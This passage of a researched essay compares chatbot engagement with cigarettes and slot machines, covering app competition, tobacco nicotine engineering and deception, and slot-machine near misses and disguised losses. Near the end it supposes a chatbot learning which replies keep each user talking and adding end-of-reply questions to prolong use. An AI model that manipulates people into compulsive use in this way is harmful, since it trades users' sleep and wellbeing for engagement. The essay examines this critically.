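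Rivals may still have reason to make chatbots addictive, despite the 86 percent figure. The single-homing result assumes that people compare the apps and pick the better one. Someone who has opened ChatGPT every night for three years and never tried another chatbot is closer to a monopolist's customer. That person may also divide the evening between ChatGPT and Instagram, so an advertising-funded chatbot can take time from companies that don't make chatbots.

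Apptopia also studied people who used one chatbot app and then downloaded another. For four pairs of apps, it compared time spent in the old app in the 30 days before and after the download. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT, but in the other three pairs, people spent more time in the old app. These increases are weak evidence against business stealing, because people may download a second chatbot during a month when they need a lot of help, which would raise their use of both. Apptopia also measured time per day of use, which would not show whether people opened the old app on fewer days.

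Until recently, companies could grow without taking many users from each other. According to Blacker, ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use in the United States fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year to January 2026, but the market grew by 152 percent. If the two figures measure the same thing, ChatGPT's own use still rose by about 65 percent. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied software developers, many of whose apps use several models at once, and found that new models both added demand and took it from existing models. One new Claude model mainly replaced an older Claude model, while Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have brought in new demand.

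That easy growth may be ending. In June 2026, the number of Americans who used the ChatGPT app each day fell by 1.7 percent, and Apptopia reports that growth in the wider market had slowed for five months in a row. When few new users are left, a company can grow only by getting more time from its existing users or taking users from competitors. The incentive to steal business is probably stronger now than in 2024.

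### Where the time comes from

Whether chatbots compete for a fixed amount of time depends on what people would otherwise be doing. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. People who took up ChatGPT might have changed their habits anyway, so the economists used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, to predict how useful it would be to that household. They then compared households with higher and lower predicted usefulness.

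The economists found that ChatGPT took time from search engines and news sites. Households spent the same total time on productive tasks, including ChatGPT, but much more time on leisure browsing, whose share of all browsing rose by about 30 percentage points. The economists think that ChatGPT made chores quicker and people spent the time they saved on fun.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but the size is hard to believe. The estimate implies that leisure browsing rose to about four and a half times its earlier level. A large difference in predicted usefulness raised the share of households that tried ChatGPT by only 2.5 percentage points, so the method would greatly exaggerate the effect if households with higher predicted usefulness had some other reason to browse more for fun. If the direction is right, though, chatbots in those years led people to give other websites more attention.

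The study doesn't cover phones or offline activities, so it can't show whether chatbots reduce the time people spend sleeping or with others. For most users, the time spent on chatbots is probably too small to matter much. Even on the day of the week they used AI most, 62 percent of the AI users in the Ipsos survey did only one or two quick tasks, and 6 percent used AI a lot.

The model fits a smaller group better. Ten percent of the AI users in the Ipsos survey had used it for friendship or companionship, and 4 percent of American adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey said they used chatbots almost constantly. In the latter survey, the most common answer about relationships was that chatbots neither helped nor hurt them. But someone who phones her sister a little less each month may not notice the change, or may not blame the chatbot.

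Researchers could learn more by paying a random group of heavy users to stay off all chatbots for three weeks and recording how they slept, whom they talked to and which other apps they opened. If the saved time went mostly to Instagram and television, chatbots would be competing with other screen activities for a nearly fixed part of the evening, and rivalry between companies would be the main concern. If people slept longer, chatbots would have been adding to their total screen time. Even a company with no rivals would then have a reason to make its chatbot addictive, and a competitor might restrain it, as long as users could tell how addictive each chatbot was before they signed up.

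## What did cigarette makers do with a habit-forming product?

In theory, a company that understands habits will design its product to strengthen them and charge users little at first and more later. Tobacco is a good test because lawsuits have made millions of the companies' internal documents public, and economists have decades of price data. The industry was also highly concentrated. *Public Policy and Market Competition* (Ciliberto and Kuminoff, 2010) reports that five companies sold 99.9 percent of American cigarettes in 1997. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half.

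### How the companies controlled nicotine

Leaves from the top of a tobacco plant contain more nicotine than leaves from the bottom, so a cigarette maker can set the dose by choosing which leaves to blend. It can also turn stems and scraps into tobacco sheets with a controlled amount of nicotine. Brown & Williamson developed a tobacco plant called Y-1 with about twice the usual nicotine. The company said it used Y-1 to keep nicotine steady while it lowered tar, the residue in smoke that contains most of the cancer-causing chemicals.

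A strong dose of nicotine makes first-time smokers sick, and a very weak one gives them little reason to continue, so more nicotine isn't always better for the seller. Ichihashi and Kim's model has the same trade-off, since addictive design makes a platform less valuable to join but increases the urge to keep using it. A cigarette company can reduce the trade-off by making strong smoke less harsh.

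Several companies treated tobacco with ammonia, which turns some of the nicotine into a form that evaporates more easily. Scientists disagree about whether this makes cigarettes more addictive. In *Effect of Ammonia in Cigarette Tobacco on Nicotine Absorption in Human Smokers* (2011), Jan van Amsterdam and colleagues found that smokers absorbed no more nicotine from a brand with more ammonia than from one with less.

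### Low-tar cigarettes

From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission measured tar and nicotine with a machine that took a two-second puff once a minute. Cigarette makers lowered the readings by putting tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke.

Suppose the machine measures 12 milligrams of tar and 1 milligram of nicotine from a cigarette. If holes in the filter let in enough air to make up half of each puff, the readings fall to 6 and 0.5. But a smoker used to a full milligram of nicotine can take bigger puffs, puff more often or cover the holes with her lips. By the time she gets her usual nicotine, she has also inhaled about 12 milligrams of tar.

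Smokers differ in how fully they compensate, but the US National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. The Federal Trade Commission withdrew its support for the test in 2008, and since 2010 American companies have not been allowed to call cigarettes "light" or "low tar".

Smokers can compensate only if the tobacco still contains plenty of nicotine. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Reducing Nicotine in Cigarettes Will Reduce Addiction and Save Lives* (2026) estimates that someone who smokes ten ordinary cigarettes a day would need to smoke at least 100 very low nicotine cigarettes to get the same dose.

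### What the companies knew

In 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1972 William Dunn, a Philip Morris scientist, described the cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine". Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

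The US government sued the major companies for fraud under civil racketeering law. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris USA* that most of them had deceived the public for decades. She found that they had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction, and had denied doing so. She also found that they had sold light cigarettes as less harmful despite knowing that smokers inhaled more deeply or smoked more to make up for the lower nicotine. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

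Kessler found that the tobacco companies had coordinated their denials since a meeting in December 1953, although in Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka's model, rivals may hide a product's harms without any agreement.

The documents and the judgment are strong evidence of intent but weaker evidence of how much the engineering mattered, because ordinary tobacco is already addictive. The companies argued in court that they had adjusted nicotine for taste and consistency. Kessler rejected this as a full explanation, but nobody knows how many fewer people would have smoked if the companies had not adjusted the nicotine.

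### Discounts for new smokers

In 1984 Diane Burrows, a researcher at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, wrote that younger adults were "the only source of replacement smokers". She estimated that no more than 5 percent of smokers start after the age of 24. A company that believes this has a reason to spend money attracting young smokers and earn it back from their later purchases.

Evidence on discounts partly supports this. In *The Impact of Retail Cigarette Marketing Practices on Youth Smoking Uptake* (2007), Sandy Slater and colleagues compared American students' smoking with the cigarette marketing in stores near their schools. Students were more likely to have moved from experimenting to regular smoking where stores offered more promotions. But companies may have offered more promotions where young people already smoked more. Even a company that ignored habits would offer discounts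 to young people, since they have less money and respond more to prices. Better evidence for the investment theory would be a company losing money on new smokers and earning it back later.

According to Ciliberto and Kuminoff, the industry's spending on promotions such as coupons and discounts rose from $0.2 billion in 1981 to $4.5 billion in 2001. Smoking was declining throughout this period, so the companies should have had less reason to invest in new smokers. Much of the money probably went into competing for existing smokers.

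Sales figures can also exaggerate how much a discount strengthens a habit. Gordon and Sun (2015), in *A Dynamic Model of Rational Addiction*, studied the purchases of 584 people in a Midwestern city over 118 weeks. In their model, a temporary price cut raises purchases much more than smoking, because smokers badly want to avoid running out and respond mainly by stocking up.

### Marlboro Friday

In 1980 Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, introduced cigarettes that cost almost as much to make as the famous brands but sold for much less. Other companies copied it, and premium brands lost customers. Marlboro's sales fell by 5.6 percent in 1992. In April 1993, Philip Morris cut the price of Marlboro by 40 cents a pack, and its rivals followed. The average American price of a pack before taxes, in 1994 dollars, fell from $1.64 in 1992 to $1.29 in 1993 and stayed low for four years.

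This fits the theory that a seller can't charge much for a habit-forming product when any rival can satisfy the same habit. Smokers were addicted to nicotine, which rivals also sold, and would pay only a limited premium for Marlboro's image.

Philip Morris's price cut fits the theory of investing in new users less well, because it applied to everyone, including millions of people who had smoked for years. The company may still have been aiming at young people, since Marlboro was by far the most popular brand among teenagers. The share of American high school students who smoked rose from 27.5 percent in 1991 to 36.4 percent in 1997, and low prices may have contributed. But the share had already reached 30.5 percent by the spring of 1993, so the price war didn't start the rise.

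### Prices after the settlement

The price war ended when the major companies settled the states' lawsuits. In agreements signed from 1997 to 1999, the main one in November 1998, they promised to pay billions of dollars a year forever. The payments shrink when sales fall, so they work like a tax, which Ciliberto and Kuminoff put at 44 cents a pack by 2002. But the companies raised prices by more than a dollar a pack, not counting increases in other taxes.

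That left at least 56 cents a pack in extra margin, assuming other costs stayed the same. Ciliberto and Kuminoff treat the lowest prices of the price war, about 95 cents a pack before taxes, as the cost of a pack, so the margin would have risen from roughly zero to at least 56 cents. Accounting records suggest a pack cost only 54 cents, in which case the margin would have risen from about 41 cents to at least 97.

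Ciliberto and Kuminoff used sales of 291 cigarette products at five supermarkets in Knoxville, Tennessee, to find out how the companies were setting prices. They estimated demand, including the effect of past smoking, and calculated what a typical pack would have cost in 2002 under six assumptions.

| How far ahead companies look | Companies compete | Companies act as one |
|---|---|---|
| Current quarter only | $3.55 | $3.74 |
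| One more quarter | $3.40 | $3.27 |
| All later quarters | $3.19 | $2.67 |

The actual price was $2.66. Companies that ignore the future charge more when they act together than when they compete, but companies that look far ahead charge 52 cents less. A company that lowers its price alone creates smokers who may later buy from its rivals. Companies acting together keep the profit from every new smoker, so they have more reason to attract smokers with low prices.

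The match with the bottom right figure is only tentative evidence that the companies colluded and invested in addiction. With the lower cost from the accounting records, far-sighted competitors would also have charged $2.67. The estimated effect of past smoking on demand was too imprecise to rule out zero, and none of the six assumptions explains the low prices before the settlement. The evidence that companies looked ahead is therefore stronger than the evidence that they colluded, but neither is conclusive.

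More recent prices seem to fit the other half of the theory, in which a company with few new customers to attract makes its profits from existing ones. Altria, which now owns Philip Morris USA, raised the price of Marlboro by 20 to 25 cents a pack in April 2026, according to CSP Daily News. Tobacco Reporter says the company has sold fewer cigarettes but earned a larger margin on them. But any company with loyal customers and weak competition might do the same, even if its product weren't addictive.

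### Did Juul start a nicotine race?

Cigarettes show that a concentrated market can produce a very addictive product, and that rivalry can make it more addictive. In 1973 Claude Teague, a researcher at R.J. Reynolds, linked Marlboro's growing sales to the chemistry of its smoke, which he thought gave nicotine a stronger impact. Reynolds then began to use ammonia, as Marlboro's maker already did. Even if ammonia did little, Reynolds was trying to win customers back by matching the nicotine impact of a competitor's cigarettes.

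E-cigarettes are a clearer case because a new company changed the market. Early e-cigarette liquid usually contained 1 to 3 percent nicotine, and stronger liquid was unpleasant to inhale. Juul, which went on sale in 2015, used 5 percent. It added an acid that made the vapour less harsh, so the stronger liquid was less likely to put off new users. By late 2018, Juul had about three-quarters of e-cigarette sales in American shops.

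Alexa Romberg and colleagues, in *Patterns of Nicotine Concentrations in Electronic Cigarettes Sold in the United States* (2019), found that the average nicotine concentration of e-cigarettes sold rose from 2.1 percent in 2013 to 4.3 percent in 2018. Juul alone could explain most of this rise, so it doesn't prove that rivals were racing each other to raise nicotine levels. If Juul had 70 percent of the market at a concentration of about 5 percent, and everyone else had stayed at 2.1 percent, the average would still have been about 4.1 percent.

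But in *Nicotine Arms Race* (2019), Robert Jackler and Divya Ramamurthi documented a wave of rival e-cigarettes imitating Juul, many as strong and some stronger. So rivalry probably raised nicotine strength, though it is unclear by how much. Many smokers also wanted a strong e-cigarette because it was a better substitute for cigarettes. For them, nicotine made the product more worth taking up, whereas for a teenager who had never smoked, it mostly made vaping hard to quit. Vaping among American high school students rose from 11.7 percent in 2017 to 27.5 percent in 2019, but flavours, advertising and Juul's easily hidden design may have mattered as much as its strength.

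Altria tried to compete with Juul, then withdrew its own e-cigarettes and paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul in December 2018. The theory of common ownership would predict that the deal reduced the pressure to take users from competitors by selling stronger products. That prediction is hard to check because many small companies remained and regulators soon began to act against Juul.

The market may soon become more crowded. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would generally not act against certain e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose makers had applied for approval but not yet received it. *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint* (2026), which challenges the policy, argues that it could let thousands of products stay on sale. Officials interviewed for Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice's *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (2026) expected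 hundreds. Most vapes that Americans use already lack approval, according to Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda*, so the policy isn't a clean test of new competition. Researchers could still compare nicotine strength between places where many new products arrive and places where few do.

### What regulation did to smoking and profits

American cigarette sales per person fell by more than half between 1971 and 2001. Higher prices, health warnings and a change in attitudes all contributed. But smokers can partly avoid a tax. Gordon and Sun find that a tax can push some people from single packs to cartons, which cost about 15 percent less per pack, so that they end up smoking more. Ciliberto and Kuminoff cite other studies in which smokers responded to higher taxes by choosing stronger cigarettes and drawing more nicotine from each.

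The settlement reduced smoking and seems to have helped the companies that signed it. By raising everyone's costs at once, it gave them an opportunity to end their price war. It also required states to collect special payments from companies that hadn't signed, which made it harder for newcomers to undercut them. And it gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales. In 2002 they and the other recipients got $9.6 billion instead of the scheduled $11.9 billion, mainly because people were buying fewer cigarettes.

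Advertising bans can help established companies too. When the United States banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio in 1971, companies no longer had to outspend each other on them, and newcomers lost a way to become known. In *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991), Woodrow Eckard found signs that competition weakened afterwards. In *The Effect of Tobacco Advertising Bans on Tobacco Consumption* (2000), Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 rich countries and found that comprehensive bans reduced smoking by about 6 percent, while partial bans did little because companies moved their spending to media the bans didn't cover.

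Limiting nicotine would target the habit more directly. In *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes* (2015), Eric Donny and colleagues gave 840 smokers free cigarettes of different strengths for six weeks. By the end, people given the weakest cigarettes (0.4 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco) smoked about 15 a day, compared with about 21 for people given ordinary-strength cigarettes. The participants could still buy normal cigarettes, so a national limit might have a larger effect, unless it created a large black market.

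FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (January 2025) proposed limiting nicotine to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which supports the rule, cites the agency's estimate that 12.9 million smokers would quit within a year. That forecast is untested, since no country has tried a limit this low on all cigarettes.

The proposed limit on nicotine in cigarettes has little chance of becoming law soon. The FDA first took up the idea in 2018, dropped it in 2019 and returned to it in 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule*. In September 2025, HHS's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), a list of planned health rules, put the proposal under "completed actions", although the FDA had never issued a final rule. The same heading included a ban on menthol cigarettes that, according to FDLI's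 *Is the FDA Nicotine-Reduction Rule for Cigarettes Dead?*, the Trump administration had withdrawn that January. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids still called the nicotine limit a proposed rule in April 2026. The proposal's formal status is therefore unclear, but no limit is in force and the government doesn't seem to be working on one, though a later administration could revive it.

Investors seem to think that a nicotine limit would hurt profits. Altria's shares rose 3.1 percent on the day in November 2019 when the earlier plan disappeared from the government's agenda, according to Fortune (2019). Voluntary alternatives are unlikely to have the same effect as a limit. 22nd Century, which makes very low nicotine cigarettes, shipped about 8,800 cartons to 1,700 new shops in the last quarter of 2025, or about five cartons per shop, according to Tobacco Reporter's *22nd Century Reports Momentum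 for VLN Products*. A less addictive product may struggle to win customers already addicted to the normal one.

Limits on the nicotine in e-cigarettes have had mixed results. The European Union has capped it at 20 milligrams per millilitre since 2016, so Juul sold a version there about a third as strong as its American one. Britain kept the cap after leaving the EU, but vaping among 11- to 17-year-olds still roughly doubled between 2021 and 2023 as cheap disposable e-cigarettes spread. A cap can stop companies from competing to sell stronger products, but they can still compete for young users in other ways.

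### How chatbots differ from cigarettes

Nicotine is a single chemical that a laboratory can measure in a leaf. A chatbot may be habit-forming because of its personality, its memory, its notifications or the questions at the end of its replies, and the company can change all of these overnight. A limit on one feature could lead the company to strengthen another. But a company that wanted to make its chatbot less compulsive could do so in days, while a cigarette maker might have to grow a new kind of tobacco plant.

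Software can also adapt to each person. A smoker has to change how she puffs to get more nicotine from a weak cigarette, but a chatbot could learn which replies keep each user talking and give more of them. The low-tar test is a useful warning because a chatbot, too, might seem harmless in a short test with a scripted user and still be hard to stop using after a year of real conversations.

The most important difference is that chatbots are useful. Nearly 70 percent of American adult smokers want to quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and much of what regular smokers get from a cigarette is relief from wanting one. If Ruth gave up her chatbot, she might sleep better but lose her Portuguese practice. A policy that halved smoking would almost certainly make people healthier, but one that halved chatbot use could easily do more harm than good. Cigarette makers could do little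 to compete by making their product better for people, while an AI company can win Ruth's business by helping her finish sooner.

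## What did slot-machine makers learn about keeping people playing?

People keep playing a slot machine because of its software, its sounds and the way it pays out, rather than a drug like nicotine, so in some respects it is a closer comparison for a chatbot than a cigarette is. Casinos used to put the machines in hallways to occupy the companions of card and dice players. By the late 1990s, according to Schüll's *Addiction by Design* (2012), the machines brought in twice as much money as all the table games combined.

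### What an hour of play costs

A slot machine pays out at random, but in the long run it keeps a predictable share of everything people bet. Gamblers call this share the house edge. If Ruth bets $1 a spin, 600 times an hour, on a machine with an 8 percent edge, an hour costs her on average

600 × $1 × 0.08 = $48

She doesn't need to bring $600, because she can keep betting her winnings.

Faster play makes an hour of gambling cost more. Schüll (2005), in *Digital Gambling*, cites an industry analyst's estimate that people play about 300 games an hour if they pull a handle and up to 600 if they press a button. Experienced gamblers reach 900. If the bet and the house edge stay the same, the average cost of an hour rises from $24 at 300 games to $48 at 600 and $72 at 900.

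Players can't see a slot machine's edge, and luck makes it very hard to work out. Suppose two machines look identical, and on both a spin costs $1 and a win pays $10. The first pays on 9.2 percent of spins, an edge of 8 percent, and the second on 8.5 percent, an edge of 15 percent. In an hour of 600 spins, a player can expect about 55 wins on the first and 51 on the second. But luck typically moves each count up or down by about seven, and in about one hour out of four the player will leave the first machine with at least as much money as she brought. She would have to play each machine for about 22 hours before the expected difference in wins was twice the typical effect of luck on that difference. Real machines are even harder to judge, because much of what they pay comes in rare, large prizes.

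Anthony Lucas and Katherine Spilde tested this on casino floors. UNLV, where Lucas works, describes a nine-month study at a casino in suburban Sydney that compared paired machines, identical except for their edges, which ranged from 7.98 to 14.93 percent. If regular players had noticed the difference, they would have moved to the lower-edge machines over time. Those machines did attract more betting, but the gap didn't grow, and the higher-edge machines earned more. A casino earns more from a 14.93 percent edge than from a 7.98 percent edge unless the higher edge reduces betting by more than 47 percent. Studies in Mexico with larger differences had similar results, as did a year-long test reported in *Examining Expanded Differences in Slot Machine Pars* (Lucas and Spilde, 2020).

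These studies changed only a few machines at a time, so they can't show what would happen if a casino raised the house edge on every machine and its regulars noticed that their money lasted longer at a competing casino.

### Why rivals compete for time

If players can't see the house edge, a casino that lowers it gives up revenue and attracts few new customers, much as the theory of hidden prices predicts. Players can tell whether a machine is comfortable, fast and lively, so makers compete on those qualities. The industry calls its goal "time on device". Schüll describes seats that keep players' legs from going numb and buttons for ordering a drink without getting up. One company's video poker machine dealt faster to people who played faster.

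Connie Jones, director of responsible gambling at the machine maker IGT, defended the company's designers by saying they think about beating Bally, a rival, and not about addiction. This motive resembles the business stealing in Ichihashi and Kim's model. Competition could produce machines that are hard to leave even if nobody at IGT wanted players to become addicted.

People who play longer don't always gamble more money, though. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes an experiment in which 1,002 experienced online gamblers played roulette at normal or reduced speed. Those on the slower game played longer but gambled less money. A casino therefore wants both long sessions and fast play, and a rule that reduced only time on a machine could miss much of the harm.

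### Random rewards

On a slot machine, every spin has the same chance of winning, whatever happened on the last one. Psychologists call this a random-ratio schedule. According to *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling*, this schedule quickly leads to frequent gambling that is hard to suppress.

Part of the reason may be that random rewards make it hard to tell when they have stopped. If a button paid Ruth every time, one failure would suggest that something had changed. If it paid one time in ten at random, any twenty presses would all fail 12 percent of the time even if nothing had changed, so she would have little reason to give up.

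People and animals often persist longer without a reward if their earlier rewards were irregular. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* reports that this persistence was stronger in frequent gamblers than in recreational ones, but it also cites researchers who consider the evidence on gambling sparse. Frequent gambling may make people more persistent, or persistent people may be more likely to gamble frequently.

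An experiment on rats avoids that problem because the researchers chose which rats got which rewards. In *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli*, one group earned a sweet drink after every 20 lever presses, while the other had to press an unpredictable number of times that averaged 20. After 55 daily sessions, all the rats received a small dose of amphetamine. The rats with unpredictable rewards moved about 50 percent more than the others, although the two groups had behaved alike after an injection of salt water. Unpredictability alone seems to have changed how the rats' brains responded to the drug, but this is only weak evidence about why some people can't leave a casino.

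### Near misses

On a machine that pays for three cherries, two cherries and a lemon is a near miss. The player loses as much money as on most other losing spins and learns nothing about the next spin.

On a digital slot machine, the maker can produce more near misses than an ordinary reel would, because the reels are only a picture and a random number determines where they stop. Suppose a reel has one jackpot symbol. If every position is equally likely, the symbol will stop just above or below the winning line twice as often as on it. If the maker programs each neighbouring position to come up five times as often as the jackpot, the symbol will stop just above or below the line ten times as often as on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a summary of Schüll's book, calls this technique clustering.

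Near misses excite people. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 41 studies of them. Ten of the eleven that measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when people sweat, found large responses. Several studies also found that people disliked near misses but wanted to keep playing after them.

The evidence that near misses keep people playing longer is much weaker. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) examines the experiments behind the idea. In one of the most cited, people played a simulated machine for money, with near misses on 15, 30 or 45 percent of spins. The machine then stopped producing wins and near misses, and the researchers counted how many more times people played. The averages were 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7, respectively. But the numbers varied so much within each group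 that a few very persistent people could have produced the peak at 30 percent. Other researchers ran three similar experiments, and only one found an effect, with the most play after a near-miss rate of 66 percent.

In another experiment, people played for longer if the near misses continued after the wins had stopped. But earlier in the experiment a near miss had come before every win, and a player who saw one had a 75 percent chance of winning on the next spin. That made it reasonable for them to keep going, which it wouldn't be on a real machine, where a near miss doesn't make a win more likely.

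Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test on students, who paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on one play in five. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. Some students then got near misses in place of the wins, and others got losses that looked less like wins. Among the 178 students who got that far, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept playing. Two experiments with eight pigeons each were also inconclusive.

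A further experiment with pigeons suggested that this kind of test can miss real effects. The birds had clearly learned that a coloured light meant food, but seeing it didn't make them persist once the food had stopped. In later online experiments with about 170 people each, players spun again sooner and bet more after near misses than after other losses. Near misses therefore probably make players spend more per hour, even if they don't make them play for longer.

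### Losses that look like wins

Suppose Ruth spreads a $1 bet across twenty lines on a slot machine, and one line pays 30 cents. She has lost 70 cents, but the machine flashes and plays a tune as if she had won. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

*Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* reports that people who bet on every line get more disguised losses, which pay out less than the total bet, than real wins. It also describes an experiment in which new players' skin responded as strongly to disguised losses as to real wins, and less strongly to ordinary losses.

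Sounds seem to affect how players respond to wins and losses. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* found that players overestimated how often they had won, and that winning sounds made the error larger. Most players also preferred the machine with the sounds. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) replaced the winning sound with a negative one for disguised losses, where the payout is smaller than the bet. Gamblers usually pause longer after a win before spinning again. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses.

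These results are more consistent than those for near misses, but they come from fewer places. About four-fifths of the studies of disguised losses that Barton and colleagues reviewed were Canadian, and Barton's and Scarfe's teams both work at the University of Waterloo. The studies also provide stronger evidence that people misjudge how often they win than that they lose more money as a result.

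Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product*, built an online slot game with 26 wins, 30 disguised losses and 44 ordinary losses in every 100 spins. A player who counted every payout as a win would think she had won 56 times rather than 26.

### How much does the design matter?

Newall and colleagues used their game to test another common feature, a choice of themes. They gave 990 British online slot players £5 each to keep or gamble. Being able to switch between four themes didn't make people play longer, so not every casino feature prolongs play. But the researchers had excluded people with the most serious gambling problems to protect them, and such ethical limits make it hard to study the people whom these features may harm most.

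Auer and Griffiths studied 763,490 sessions at a European online casino for *The relationship between structural characteristics and gambling behaviour* (2022). Newall and colleagues report that eight design features explained only 7.7 percent of the variation in how many bets people made. This suggests that differences between people, or features the researchers didn't measure, matter more than those eight. Design could still have a large effect, because a feature that every game shares can't explain why some people make more bets than others. If every game in the casino were twice as fast, for example, everyone might lose much more and the 7.7 percent might not change.

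### The machine zone

Schüll did her research in Las Vegas between 1992 and 2007. She went to Gamblers Anonymous meetings, interned at a clinic for gambling problems, and interviewed designers and executives. Many gamblers told her they no longer played to win but to stay in what they called the zone, a trance in which time, money and other people stopped mattering. Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk who sometimes gambled away whole paychecks in two days, compared it to being in the eye of a storm. In MIT News' *Going for broke*, Schüll says a jackpot can annoy such players because the machine may freeze and interrupt them.

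These gamblers are in effect paying $48 an hour for time in the zone, and prizes mainly let them buy more of it. Some people may think that is worth the money, just as others think a concert is. But many of Schüll's gamblers wanted to stop. They were also quite unlike the naive users in O'Donoghue and Rabin's theory. One of them, Katrina, wrote to Schüll that part of her mind was fully aware of what was happening but could do little to help. She may have been naive when she started, but by then she would have learned nothing new from a warning.

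Schüll's ethnography is good evidence that the zone exists and that people as different as a waitress and a wealthy businessman describe it in similar words. It can't show how common the zone is, because she met most of her gamblers through Gamblers Anonymous and the clinic. It also can't show how much less Mollie would have gambled on a slower machine.

Schüll has strong evidence that designers tried to make people play longer and faster, because they said so at trade shows and in recorded interviews. But she doesn't think they set out to addict anyone, and most of them treated their work as strictly separate from gambling addiction. Her interviews mostly show people who measured revenue without asking where it came from, whereas the tobacco documents show companies that knew their product was addictive and denied it.

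### Who provides the revenue?

A large part of gambling revenue came from people with gambling problems. *Addiction by Design* cites estimates of between 30 and 60 percent, although only about 5 percent of adults had such problems at any given time. In its 2010 report *Gambling*, Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that problem gamblers there accounted for about 40 percent of spending on machines. If 5 percent of adults provide 40 percent of the revenue, each of them spends about 13 times as much as the average other adult. These estimates are old and depend on how researchers define a gambling problem, but even if the lowest is right, a casino would have a strong reason not to check whether its best customers have one.

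Online betting lets people gamble without leaving home. Most American states have legalized sports betting since 2018, at different times, so economists can compare states before and after the change. Scott Baker and colleagues found in *Gambling Away Stability* (2024) that households paid for their bets by saving and investing less, not by cutting back on other entertainment. Households already short of money also overdrew their bank accounts more often. Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues found in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (2024) that bankruptcies rose by roughly 25 to 30 percent after online betting became legal. Average credit scores hardly changed, so the damage was probably concentrated in a small group.

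A betting app also records more about its customers than an old slot machine did. In Scientific American's *How ‘Dark Patterns’ in Sports Betting Apps Keep Users Gambling*, the gambling researcher Heather Wardle says that companies use records of what people bet on, and when, to decide which offers to send them. She asks what tobacco companies would have done if they had known every time a smoker took out a cigarette.

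### What stake limits achieved

A maximum bet directly limits what an hour of play costs. In *Structural Changes to Electronic Gaming Machines* (2005), Louise Sharpe and colleagues put modified machines in Australian gambling venues and observed 779 people playing them. On machines with a maximum bet of one dollar, people played for less time, made fewer bets, lost less money, and drank and smoked less. The researchers concluded that slower reels and limits on large banknotes were less promising.

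In April 2019, Britain cut the maximum bet on the roulette machines in its betting shops from £100 to £2. With one spin every 20 seconds and a house edge of 2.7 percent, the average loss at the maximum bet fell from about £486 an hour to about £10. But the same machines also offered slot games with a £2 limit, and some gamblers moved to those. At 600 spins an hour and an 8 percent edge, a gambler betting £2 a spin on slots loses an average of £96 an hour. The pandemic closed the shops less than a year after the cut, which makes its effect on gambling problems hard to measure. In 2025, Britain also limited online slots to £5 a spin, or £2 for people under 25.

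### More competition or more machines?

The number of gambling machines in the United States rose from 500,000 in 1996 to nearly 870,000 in 2008, according to *Addiction by Design*. In Las Vegas, people could play them in supermarkets, petrol stations and even car washes. If harm rose as well, it might be because companies were competing to build more absorbing machines, or simply because the machines were easier to reach. These two explanations are also hard to separate for legal sports betting, which brought rival companies and easy access at once.

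Norway removed all its privately run slot machines in 2007 and later introduced Multix terminals, which a single state-owned company operates. In a 2009 study of the ban, Ingeborg Lund found that people gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems afterwards, with no sign that they had moved to other games. But Norway had fewer machines as well as fewer companies. Only 31,109 people used the new terminals at the time of the study *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior* (Leino, Torsheim and colleagues, 2014).

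The evidence that access causes harm is therefore better than the evidence that competition does. Studying a casino with no local rivals wouldn't show what happens without competition, because the casino may buy its machines from IGT and Bally, which compete with each other everywhere. To separate the effects of access and competition, researchers would need to compare places with similar numbers of machines but different numbers of companies making and running them.

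### Analogies with chatbots

In Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026), Schüll identifies four features of slot machines that later appeared in social media and video apps: solitude, the lack of a stopping point, speed, and giving people almost what they want. None of this research involved chatbots, so it offers analogies rather than measurements of their effects on people.

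The first two apply easily to chatbots. Ruth usually chats alone, so nobody is there to yawn or look at the clock and prompt her to stop, and the conversation has no set end. A slot machine stops when the player runs out of money, but if Ruth pays a flat fee, she can continue until she reaches a message limit or falls asleep. A question at the end of each reply also gives her a reason to send one more message when she might have stopped.

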